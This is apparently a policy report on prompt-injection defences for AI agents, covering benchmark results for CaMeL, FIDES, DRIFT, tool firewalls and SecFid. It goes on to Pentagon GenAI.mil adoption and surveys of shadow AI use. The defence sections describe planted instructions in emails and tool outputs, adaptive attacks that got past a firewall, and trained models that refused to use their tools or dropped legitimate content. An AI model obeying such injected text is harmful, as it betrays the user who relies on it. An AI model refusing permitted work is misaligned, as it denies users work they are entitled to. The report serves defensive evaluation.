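Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: a Slack messaging account, a bank account, a travel-booking service, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The agent reads the file and calls a simulated payment program, and the test software checks whether the agent made the right payment.

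In the attack tests, researchers plant an instruction in something the agent will read, such as the body of an email, and frame it as an important message. They pair every task in a setting with every attacker's goal for that setting, which gives 629 or 949 attack tests depending on the version. They report utility without an attack, utility under attack, and the attack success rate. Utility without an attack matters most to staff, because most office email is harmless and any drop in it would affect their work every day.

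In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found flaws in how these tests are scored. Some planted instructions overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have finished the task. One check failed agents that sent the right summary and then another message, because it required the recipient's inbox to hold exactly one new message. After the researchers corrected such problems, undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%. Older figures for task completion under attack are therefore probably too low.

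### Planning before reading

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, a defence that finishes its plan before it reads anything from outside. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material and pulls out the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each action against a written policy.

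Suppose the clerk asks the tool to send the caterer's new menu to the unit's mailing list. Before opening any email, CaMeL would plan to find the caterer's latest one, extract the menu and send it to the list. A hidden line in the email could still corrupt the menu, but it couldn't add another step or change the address.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a drop of about one-twelfth.

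Other figures for CaMeL are lower. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list it at 54% with GPT-4o, compared with the 83% they measured with no defence. The 54% is a published figure, which they used because they could not fully reproduce the results. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, completed about 38% of tasks with CaMeL and 64% with no defence. The choice of model probably explains much of the spread, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, and weaker models are bad at this.

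CaMeL also uses more computing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. With GPT-4o mini, Li and colleagues found that it used about seven times as many tokens in total. The extra wait would hardly matter for a pump order that takes an officer an hour, but it would be annoying for a quick question.

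Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, and a rule that suits one task can be wrong for the next. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, examines CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo payments, which roughly requires the recipient to come from the user's own request. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a vendor's email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details are in the email. The rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so when the agent looks up a price on the web, text planted on the page could make it overpay a recipient the user named.

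### Labelling untrusted data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with whether an outsider could have written it and who may read it. The agent can choose its steps as it goes, but once untrusted text enters its context, FIDES treats whatever the agent produces next as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

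If applied strictly, this would stop an agent from doing much after it opened its first email. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text into a variable, a named container that the agent can pass to a tool without reading the text. To get information from the text, the agent can query a separate model that has no tools. The agent can also read the text itself, but then it can no longer take consequential actions.

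Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no rules, with the rules alone, and with FIDES, which adds the variables. The table shows the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Tasks where the next step depends on data | No rules | Rules alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
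| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% with the rules, then rose to 50% with the variables, but successful attacks fell from 152 to none.

Task completion under FIDES fell most in banking and Slack, where over 40% of tasks depend on data. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Few travel tasks depend on data, and completion fell there because GPT-4o was bad at using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, close to GPT-4o's rate without the rules. Better models should therefore recover part of the loss without loosening the rules, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

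The rules also don't protect the content of an answer. A planted line can make the separate model return an empty summary, and the agent will pass it on. A supply officer who relies on that summary can miss information, just as with a read-only tool.

### Counting approvals

In those tests a blocked action fails, whereas office software could ask someone to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this made the earlier comparisons uneven. The defended agents had to finish without human help, while the undefended ones acted as though somebody had approved everything they did. The researchers therefore counted the approvals each agent would need. Most of them work at Microsoft, and several also worked on FIDES.

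With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent with labels, which asks only when a rule would block the action, completed just as many tasks with 32 approvals, and FIDES needed 19. When nobody was available to approve actions, the first agent completed 24% of tasks, the second 36% and FIDES 50%. On this measure, information-flow control makes the agent more useful.

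Their own design, Prudentia, tells the agent the rules so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks with no approvals. It also lets the user endorse a whole piece of untrusted text, so if an email lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37) and completed only slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

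The counts come from runs without attacks, and they assume that the user approves every request on tasks that succeed. Endorsing an email is also riskier than approving one action, because a user who misses a hidden line endorses that too. Prudentia did best on WASP, a test of agents that use websites, where it blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But the tasks there were easy, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and could do both without reading anything an outsider had written.

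### Letting the plan change

DRIFT starts from a fixed plan, as CaMeL does, but lets the agent depart from it. The software allows unplanned steps that only read data. If an unplanned step would change data or contact someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's request, and the software asks the user about doubtful steps. A separate filter checks whatever the agent reads and removes instructions that conflict with the request. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo.

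| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that the agent may depart from | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with the filter | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan lowered task completion by 20 percentage points. Relaxing it recovered 15 of those points but let more than twice as many attacks succeed. Adding the filter then reduced successful attacks to below the fixed plan's level and lowered completion by about one more point. Most of the fixed plan's losses came on tasks of three or more steps, and on shorter tasks it did about as well as the flexible version. The test counted every referral to the user as a refusal, so completion might fall less in an office where someone is available to answer.

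These numbers are a good reason to use flexible plans, but the judge and the filter are both language models, so clever wording could fool them. When Li and colleagues aimed attacks at the filter, the success rate rose only to about 2%, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that other attacks would fail. Letting the agent read freely is also too permissive if it includes web pages, because the agent can leak data in the address of a page it requests.

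### Rewriting what the tools return

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler defence, called a tool firewall. A second model rewrites everything a tool returns and leaves out any instruction unrelated to the user's task. The agent keeps all its permissions. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74% of tasks, compared with 83% with no defence. Their appendix lists 68% for the same defence and model. Adding a second firewall, which strips private details from what the agent sends to its tools, lowered completion to 58%. On τ-bench, a test built on simulated conversations with users, the first firewall also stopped every attack, and completion rose from 52% to 59%.

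The firewall blocked every attack in the standard benchmark, but stronger attacks got through. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, Bhagwatkar and colleagues disguised their instructions as routine metadata, then had a model rewrite the failed ones over ten rounds, using what it knew about the defence. Together, these attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the firewall and 76% of the time against a rival filter. The firewall is still a lightweight and useful layer of defence, but its perfect benchmark score mostly shows that the benchmark's attacks were weak.

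### Content that goes missing

Completion rates can also hide a loss of quality, because an agent may finish a task with part of the material missing. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with planted instructions that are also part of the data. In one example, the user asks for a translation of some product reviews, which include an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A hijacked model writes only that the product is terrible, while a model working correctly translates the instruction along with everything else. Some models leave the instruction out of the translation and still get full marks on an ordinary attack test.

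Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model and defence on 1,168 such examples. Security was the share of planted instructions that the model did not obey, and fidelity was the share that it did not drop. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 97% but obeyed more than half of the instructions. Training it with SecAlign, which rewards a model for following the user over instructions in the data, raised security to 99% but lowered fidelity to 71%. A smaller Llama model with another defence, Defensive Tokens, reached 98% security but dropped more than half of the content. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% for security and 68% for fidelity, and GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 83%. Giving models more time to reason raised security by about 13 percentage points on average but did not improve fidelity.

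The same thing happened with agents. Across 252 scenarios with tools, security was between 94% and 100%, while fidelity ranged from 32% to 73%.

This could be a serious problem in a military office, where ordinary correspondence is full of instructions. A model trained to ignore commands in its data may treat a line telling units to submit their fuel reports by Friday as an injection. If the model leaves that line out of its summary, the unit misses the deadline. Restricting the tool's permissions, even to summarising and translating only, would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the model itself.

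Developers can probably fix much of this loss. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), Hermon and colleagues retrained a SecAlign model to prefer processing suspicious text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On an editing task that the training had not covered, fidelity rose from 47% to 83%, and security stayed at 99%. They left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work, so the retrained model may be less secure than these results suggest.

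### Damage from training

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, attribute a more basic failure to the same sort of training. They tested small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on AgentDojo's tasks and looked at the first action each one took, before it had read any outside text. Undefended Llama 3 8B produced a valid first action 97% of the time. The version trained with SecAlign did so 53% of the time and otherwise refused to use its tools. A version trained with StruQ, which uses markers to separate instructions from data, did so 23% of the time and mostly produced malformed output. Li and Zhao also report that SecAlign lowered task completion from 87% to 64% on Llama 3 8B, and from 51% to 1% on Mistral 7B.

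Those completion rates seem to include any run that ended before the step limit, whether or not the work was right, since completed tasks and timeouts add up to exactly 100% for every model in the results. That would explain how an eight-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o did in the firewall tests.

The damage doesn't seem to be inherent in this kind of training either. Meta's own version of SecAlign lowered a Llama 3.1 8B model's task completion by only one point in the same tests. The most likely explanation is that crude defence training can ruin a small model as an agent, but careful training doesn't have to. An agency can easily check for this damage by running harmless tasks on a model before and after the training.

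### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

With a fixed plan, an agent can complete tasks that only require values from outside text, such as a price or a menu, but not tasks where it must learn from the text what to do. Attackers also put instructions in the text, so a defence that stops the agent from following them also stops it from following a vendor's emailed instructions on how to register for a delivery slot.

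AgentDojo has few tasks of this kind. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 require the agent to make a new plan partway through. Costa and colleagues use a broader category, tasks in which the agent has to see a result before it can settle on its actions, and their percentages work out to about 20 of the 97. AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 harder tasks that all require replanning. They take seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and some of the outside text contains instructions the agent needs, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

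Undefended GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks. It completed 30% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is a poor measure of security because the agent completed no tasks.

The results for a defence called the tool filter may be the most relevant to permission limits, because the filter applies least privilege to each task. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools that the task seems to need, and the software removes the rest. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the filter reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 58% to 7%, while task completion fell from 83% to 73%. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed only 8% of tasks with the filter, because it had removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be necessary. An administrator who sets permissions for an office in advance has to make the same guess with less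 information, because the filter is applied after the user has made a request.

Screening the text for injections did no better. With two of the three detectors Li and colleagues tried, GPT-4o completed 10% of tasks or fewer, because the detectors could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The best compromise was a larger model from Meta with SecAlign training, which completed 55% of tasks while 9% of attacks succeeded.

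AgentDyn probably overstates how much defences would lower task completion in an office. It shares some designers with DRIFT, and they had a reason to want a test on which fixed plans fail, although DRIFT itself did badly. CaMeL's score of zero may be partly due to missing policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, omits CaMeL on these tasks because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each setting. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. If a clerk could answer one question midway, the agents might complete many of the tasks they failed, which is Kolluri and colleagues' argument for counting approvals.

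### Would the results hold for military work?

Xiang and colleagues think that existing benchmarks create a false sense of both utility and security. The tasks are short, often three or four steps, and nothing unexpected happens in them. In one of their examples, an agent must fetch last week's sales figures from a web service whose address has changed. A useful agent would look up the new address, while one with a fixed plan would repeat the failed call. They also object that the attacks use fixed wording and that the attacker's goal is usually unlike the user's task, such as posting misinformation when the user asked for a summary. A real attacker might keep the user's task and change only a detail, such as raising a payment from $100 to $1,000.

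Both criticisms seem right, and both suggest that the defences would do worse in practice than on AgentDojo. The tasks are too simple to show how much fixed plans lower task completion, and the attacks are weak enough to make every defence look safer than it is, especially filters and trained models.

Some military office work is close to what AgentDojo simulates. An agent could plan most of the pump order in advance, and a loss like CaMeL's seven points is a plausible estimate for it with a good model. Much other staff work arrives as instructions, such as an email from a higher headquarters requesting readiness figures in a set format by a deadline. If the officer just tells the agent to deal with the email, the agent can't plan before reading it, and the results for banking, Slack and AgentDyn suggest that strict defences would block a large part of such work.

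A military network can often verify who sent an email, an advantage that the benchmarks leave out. Costa and colleagues treated the body of every email as untrusted, whoever had sent it, if any attack in AgentDojo used that field. An administrator in the department could instead label signed internal mail as trusted and let the agent act on it, which would probably restore many of the tasks that depend on data. But an attacker who took over one officer's account could then give orders to every agent that treats mail from that account as trusted, and a signed message can still quote or attach text from outside.

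Planted instructions hijacked undefended GPT-4o in more than half of AgentDojo's attack tests, far more often than in tests of the best current models, so a strict defence now prevents fewer hijackings than these figures suggest. Newer models should also be better at working within a defence's rules, as o1 was with FIDES, so the loss in task completion has probably shrunk too, but mainly for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

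Most of these tests also concern agents that can act, while many of the department's approved tools mainly read and draft. Most of the work lost with those tools comes from records they cannot access and forms they cannot fill in, and none of these benchmarks measures that loss. SecFid is the closest to how such tools are used daily, because it covers translation, editing and extracting facts from a text. An office could repeat its method on its own correspondence by counting how many real instructions the tool's summaries keep.

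## What have the approved tools been worth to military and agency staff?

More than half of the Defense Department's staff have used its approved language-model tools, and about half a million people seem to use them almost every day. That is decent evidence that many staff find them useful. But the department has published counts of users and anecdotes about time saved, not measurements of how long the work takes or how good it is. Civil agencies in Britain and Australia have better evidence, although most of it is staff's own estimates of how much time they saved.

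### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the chatbot NIPRGPT for the department's unclassified network. It opened in June 2024, when leaders wanted troops to have a secure alternative to public chatbots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months. By the end of 2025, about 700,000 people across the department had used it, though the Army had blocked it on its networks.

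The Army had CamoGPT and Ask Sage. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* notes that CamoGPT cannot reach the web but can handle classified material on the department's secret network. Ask Sage offers models from several companies, and the Army limits how many tokens staff can use. In May 2026 the Army offered unlimited tokens. By mid-June the shared pool was empty and the limits were back, according to an email to staff at its Combat Capabilities Development Command. A shortage of computing can therefore stop staff from using the tools for their work, just as a security rule can. Defences such as CaMeL, which use several times as many tokens, would make the shortage worse.

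The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026 but closed it on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* quotes a memo in which the service conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". Chat histories and workspaces were lost when NIPRGPT closed, and the Air Force provided no export tool, so staff had to copy out or rebuild anything they had kept only there. Some had a lot to rebuild; Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a workflow for buying space systems that staff had created with NIPRGPT, with Excel templates and separate instructions for each group involved.

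By early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Army also kept its older tools.

### How many people use it?

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by early February and 1.5 million by mid-June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The total was still 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform at the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

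The reported user figures conflict. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform since it opened. Two days later, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the summer's total, or the weekly figure may count people twice if they use both Gemini and ChatGPT. If the weekly figure is right, the new models probably brought in many people.

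Officials also disagree about how often people use GenAI.mil. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 use the platform "pretty much every day". Mazol's number is more believable. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt per working day, that would be over 30 million prompts a month, but the CDAO counted only "tens of millions" in the platform's first six months.

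The usual starting point for these comparisons is even less reliable. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) gets its percentage by comparing 1.5 million users with that figure. But NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people by then, and Mazol dates the same 80,000 to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. The 80,000 may cover only commercial products or only regular users. Compared with NIPRGPT's total, 1.5 million is roughly double, which is still fast growth for six months.

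Staff also built 103,000 agents in the first five weeks of Agent Designer and ran them 1.1 million times by mid-April. Breaking Defense defines a session as one user using one agent once, so the average agent had run about 11 times. The official who supplied the figures put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week. The average over the first five weeks was more than 220,000, so use had probably fallen after the initial curiosity. The current rate was about one agent session a week for every seven people who had ever used the platform, so most of any value the platform provided in April must have come from ordinary chat.

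All these numbers also reflect pressure to use the tool, and someone who logs in only once still counts as a user. Hegseth had told everyone to use AI daily, and the Navy made the platform mandatory.

### What staff said about it

The most detailed account of staff opinion is DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, from the platform's second week. The reporters spoke to a range of current and former personnel, most anonymously, so the article shows what kinds of reaction existed but not how common each was.

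An infantry corporal drafted standard operating procedures for an entire company by giving the model an outline and saying what each part should achieve. The output included points the corporal had not considered, and superiors praised the result. Other troops used the model for awards packages, performance reviews, memos and orders. A reservist who tried it on 60-day training plans found them usable, but they lacked the military's own terms and contained some "AI slop". All of these drafting jobs need only what the user types or uploads, so tight permissions did little to limit the model's usefulness for them.

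A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force declined to use the platform until someone explained which workflows it was for. The department had promised free training at launch, but users had seen none. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list. Staff like this leader needed guidance, and wider permissions would not have helped them.

The sharpest complaint came from a defence official who told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. This is the closest thing to direct testimony that a weaker approved tool annoyed staff who had used a stronger one, but it is one anonymous remark about a platform that was days old. The official also did not list the missing functions. In the same article, a senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the department had supplied, if not the best. The two officials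 could both be right, since GenAI.mil could have a better model but fewer functions than NIPRGPT.

An official quoted in the article also objected that Gemini on GenAI.mil drew on stored web content by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". Earlier tools had instead let staff search collections of documents they had chosen. Users could switch off the web content, but nobody had shown them how. For that official, a tool with less access to outside text would have been more useful as well as safer.

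### Weeks of work in hours

Senior officials have described large time savings. Michael told reporters that staff were finishing a two-week task in three hours, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*. In June he said an annual report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 staff hours now takes five. The CDAO says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days".

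None of these claims came with a list of tasks, the number of people timed or a method. "Two weeks" is ambiguous. It could mean 80 hours of one person's work, and cutting that to three hours would be astonishing. But many office tasks take two weeks because the drafter is waiting for replies and signatures, and may involve only a day of work. The 200 hours could likewise cover gathering data, drafting, legal review and approval, while the five hours cover only a draft.

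The report example is at least plausible for drafting, which current models do well, but the total savings would be small for a department of this size. Rogelberg cites a count of about 1,400 required reports to Congress in 2020. If each took five hours instead of 200, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff in a workforce of some three million. Larger savings would have to come from routine work that far more people do.

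Jacob Glassman, another senior research official, gave a similar example in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A short-staffed team used the platform to write a report to Congress and, about a week later, called the report the best they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and only the people who wrote it judged its quality. He also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, comparing this to measuring what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters.

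That is too pessimistic. The department could ask 50 officers to draft the same report, let a randomly chosen half use GenAI.mil, time everyone, and have reviewers grade the reports without knowing who had used it. This would show whether the tool really cuts 200 hours of work to five, though it would miss slow changes in how offices are organised, which is probably what Glassman had in mind.

Vendors' claims deserve even more caution. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Launches Generative AI Platform in Groundbreaking Move* repeats a claim by Ask Sage's chief executive that developers write code 35 times faster with the tool.

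### The Wharton estimate

In the best-known estimate of the military's possible gain, Stiles and Netessine (2025) calculated that generative AI could raise output per hour among active-duty troops and civil servants by as much as 17%. Their paper, *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, appeared in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it cannot be evidence of what the platform achieved.

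They sorted about 1.9 million people into five broad groups and matched each group to a private-sector occupation that researchers had already studied. The appendix, on the website of the Wharton School's Mack Institute, lists the matches.

| Military group | People | Occupation in the borrowed study | Assumed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | 132,220 | Call-centre workers | 14.0% |
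| Intermediate office work | 69,612 | People doing mid-level writing tasks | 40.0% |
| Technical roles | 26,322 | Programmers | 55.8% |
| Field operations | 824,666 | Physicians | 6.5% |
| Administration and knowledge work | 849,046 | Consultants | 25.1% |

They then applied each gain to all 2,080 hours in a working year and added up the results to get 17.2%. About 65% of the total comes from the last row, so the estimate depends mainly on whether 849,046 military administrators resemble the consultants in one experiment.

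The biggest problem with this estimate is that it applies the gains to every working hour. The studies measured particular tasks, such as writing a short business document, and no one spends all 2,080 working hours a year on such tasks. If the tools helped with only half of each person's hours, the same method would give 8.6%.

The row for field operations is also weak. In the trial with physicians, they took longer over each case with GPT-4. Stiles and Netessine assumed a gain of 6.5% anyway, because they expected fewer errors to reduce rework eventually. Setting that gain to zero lowers the total to 14.4%.

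The estimate is too low because it treats the writing study's finding, that people took 40% less time, as a 40% increase in output. Someone who needs 40% less time per document can write 67% more documents in the same number of hours. The models in these studies are also several generations old, and today's would probably help more with the same tasks.

The method doesn't account for security limits. It assigns the same 25.1% to a supply officer whether or not the officer's tool can access the stock records. The 17% is therefore a rough projection of what the technology might do if staff could use it as freely as the people in the experiments. It doesn't measure what the department has saved or what has been lost because of the limits.

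SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, another projection, matches 131 Army specialties to civilian jobs and finds that AI could affect between 25% and 64% of an officer's daily workload. These percentages can't be converted into hours saved, because an affected task may become a little faster or disappear altogether.

### Trials in civil agencies

The UK's Government Digital Service ran a much larger trial than any the Defense Department has published. It gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations during the last three months of 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which is about 6% of a working day and roughly a third of the Wharton estimate. The figure comes from users' own estimates in a survey. People are poor at judging how long a task would have taken without help, and they may leave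 out the time they spend correcting drafts.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. As well as using surveys, it compared people with and without Copilot on set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and with more mistakes. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity, though the evaluation was not designed mainly to test this.

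Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gave Copilot to about 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies for the first half of 2024. Participants estimated that they saved up to an hour when they summarised information, wrote first drafts or searched for documents. Only about a third used it every day.

These trials suggest that a tool that reads and drafts text saves office staff a modest amount of time, much less than the Pentagon's anecdotes imply. The Excel result is probably out of date, because models have become far better at data analysis since 2024. The trials may also overstate how much time GenAI.mil saved at launch, because Copilot could search a user's email and files, while GenAI.mil users had to upload everything.

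### Nobody held the staff constant

Measuring what staff lose to a restriction would require giving the same people the same tasks with more and less restricted versions of one tool. None of the deployments and trials described here did that. The Department for Business and Trade compared Copilot with no Copilot, the surveys asked people to imagine working without it, and the Defense Department counted users.

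The switch from NIPRGPT came closest to a natural experiment, because it moved many experienced users to a different tool within weeks. The Air Force said NIPRGPT had given it real-world usage data, so it could have timed a few common tasks before and after the change. The result would still have been hard to interpret, because the model, the search functions and the publicity all changed at once.

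The department could run a cleaner test whenever it connects GenAI.mil to internal records. It could give a random half of the supply offices the connection a month early and compare how long the same orders take in both halves, including the time spent checking the tool's work. It would need to time the orders rather than count usage, because lacking access to stock records could lead officers to use the tool either less or more. An officer may give up on it, or may type five prompts and upload three files to get an answer that a connected tool would have given at once.

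## How common is unsanctioned chatbot use, and what does it expose?

No published survey seems to have measured how many US military or federal staff use unapproved AI tools. The closest figure comes from an international survey of professionals, in which about 27% of those in government said they used such tools. The harm is even harder to measure, because an agency usually can't see what its staff type into an outside chatbot.

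The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances and oversees security at defence contractors, issued a bulletin on shadow AI in June 2026. It warned of data leaks and other security risks, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The agency described two forms of shadow AI, using outside chatbots for official work and using unreviewed AI features in approved software, and said staff do both to be more productive. Its statistics came from a security vendor's report, so the bulletin shows that counterintelligence officials are worried, but not how many of the Defense Department's own staff use shadow AI.

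The second form is easy to miss. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* gives grammar checkers and report editors as examples, and warns that many government workers may not realise these can expose sensitive text to unvetted services. A supply officer who clicks a button to tidy up a paragraph may not think of it as using AI, so surveys that ask people about their use of AI tools probably undercount this form.

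### Surveys of public servants

The 27% figure comes from Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute. It covers the government respondents to a larger survey, Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), in which 34% of all respondents admitted using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the survey covered 1,816 people in 62 countries, all working in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk or global trade.

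The government respondents were therefore mostly people such as lawyers and tax officials, and many were probably not American. Butler doesn't say how many there were, but if there were 200, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to these professions, so it benefits if employers worry about what staff use instead. Still, 27% is the best available figure for government, because the question was about unsanctioned tools and the answer covers all the government respondents.

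Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), sponsored by Google, surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. These are the people most likely to do so, and the percentages don't cover other public servants. Some use that managers don't know about may also be approved. For example, a corporal who drafts a memo on GenAI.mil without telling the sergeant has broken no rule.

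Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis*, a page from a company that sells data-security software, nevertheless presents both numbers as a warning for US federal agencies. The survey had only 301 US respondents. Of those who used AI at work, 89% said they could get AI tools through their organisation, so most of them were not in the situation that the 64% and 70% figures describe.

A Gallup survey gives a rough upper limit on unapproved use. In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of public-sector employees said they used AI at least a few times a year, and 21% at least several times a week, Smart Cities Dive reports. Those figures include approved tools, so if people answered honestly, fewer than 43% were using unapproved ones, and probably far fewer. Use has surely grown since then, but so has the supply of approved tools.

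### Surveys of private firms

News reports in June 2026 said that about two thirds of workers had used AI at work without approval. The number comes from PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers outside IT for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. The workers were in four countries, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

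The title overstates the result. The 66% covers only people who had used AI for work, so the share of all office workers must be lower. They were also asked whether they had ever used a tool they believed company policy did not allow, so someone who did so once in 2023 counts the same as someone who does it every day.

Other surveys used different questions. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey* covers 500 full-time employees in the United States.

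| Source | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | Office workers at large companies who had used AI for work | Ever using AI at work when they believed policy forbade it | 66% |
| Hale | Workers | Using unapproved tools every month | About 50% |
| SecurityInfoWatch | US full-time employees | Using banned AI tools on the job | 45% |
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals in law, tax and related fields | Using tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% |
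| Butler | The government professionals in the same survey | The same | About 27% |

Figures were higher in the surveys that asked about banned or forbidden tools, even though "not sanctioned" should cover more, since it includes tools on which the employer has no rule. Who was surveyed probably matters more than the wording, as lawyers and tax advisers may be more careful with documents than most office workers.

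Another PagerDuty result gives reason to doubt its 66% figure. Of the people who had broken the rules, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both figures were right, employers would have formally warned or disciplined nearly a third of the AI users surveyed over AI, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have answered carelessly, or counted a reminder email as a warning.

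The survey is more useful on what people share. It found that 88% had put work information into a public AI tool, most commonly emails and other correspondence (43%) and meeting notes (40%), followed by customer data (34%), financial information (31%) and confidential documents or strategies (31%). Many of these people were probably allowed to do so. In the Defense Department, though, ordinary emails and meeting notes often contain controlled unclassified information (CUI), so putting them into a public tool would break a rule.

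The true rate of unsanctioned use in the department is probably lower than the private-sector figures, because the department blocks some chatbots on its networks and staff can lose a clearance for mishandling information. But blocking chatbots on the office network doesn't stop staff from using them on their phones, and half of PagerDuty's respondents said they had used a personal device to do work tasks with AI.

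### The assessment Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to review how well the department secures its AI and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to assess the risks from both authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from companies based in foreign countries of concern. The law also gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that covers data leakage and prompt injection.

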